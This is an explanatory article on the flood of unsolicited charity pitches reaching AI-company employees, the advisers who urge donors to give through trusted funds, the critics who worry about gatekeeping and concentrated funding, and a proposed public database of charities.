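The adviser on global health charities also directs donations for employees at leading AI companies. Some of these employees say they receive up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers, and suspect that the senders scraped or guessed their addresses. Considering 20 emails for ten minutes each would take more than three hours a week. When someone in a group chat asked for suggestions to pass on to Anthropic employees, members flooded the chat with their own projects, many of which didn't fit the request.

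Each charity has a good reason to send its email, since a single reply could pay for years of work. But if 200 charities each write to 50 employees, the employees get 10,000 pitches, and all the charities have spent money on fundraising without gaining much advantage over one another. A specialist who advises large donors to animal charities worries that the competition will also reward dishonesty. In their experience, fundraisers sometimes present a project to reduce chicken suffering as a climate project because the donor cares about the climate, or request a meeting to get advice and then ask for money. Donors who feel deceived may give less the next year, even to charities that were honest with them.

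Both advisers want charities to stop pitching employees directly and instead win the confidence of evaluators and funds that employees already trust. The first adviser adds that a costed plan for growth would help a charity stand out. Most of the Anthropic employees the second adviser has spoken to would rather choose a fund manager than judge charities one by one.

A fundraiser objected that she had won donations through unsolicited approaches, and that this advice tells less connected groups to wait for gatekeepers to let them in. She also noted that the first adviser runs a fund and an advisory business, both of which he had mentioned in the same post. He conceded that it was "at best convenient" for an intermediary to recommend intermediaries, but still thought unsolicited approaches almost never worked.

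Another critic worried that the existing funds are few and think alike, so relying on them would leave a few dozen people in charge of most of the money. Much of it could go through a single organisation. América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica* describes Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, as well placed to channel the new donations. The first adviser shares some of this concern and would prefer two organisations like Coefficient Giving to one twice the size.

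Asking charities to hold back from contacting donors is fair only if charities without connections have another way to reach them. A public database such as grantmaking.ai lets a charity describe its work and its room for more funding once, and donors can look when they have time. Independent advisers could search it for projects that the large funds have missed. Employees who enjoy hearing from charities directly could say so there, and fundraisers could contact only them.
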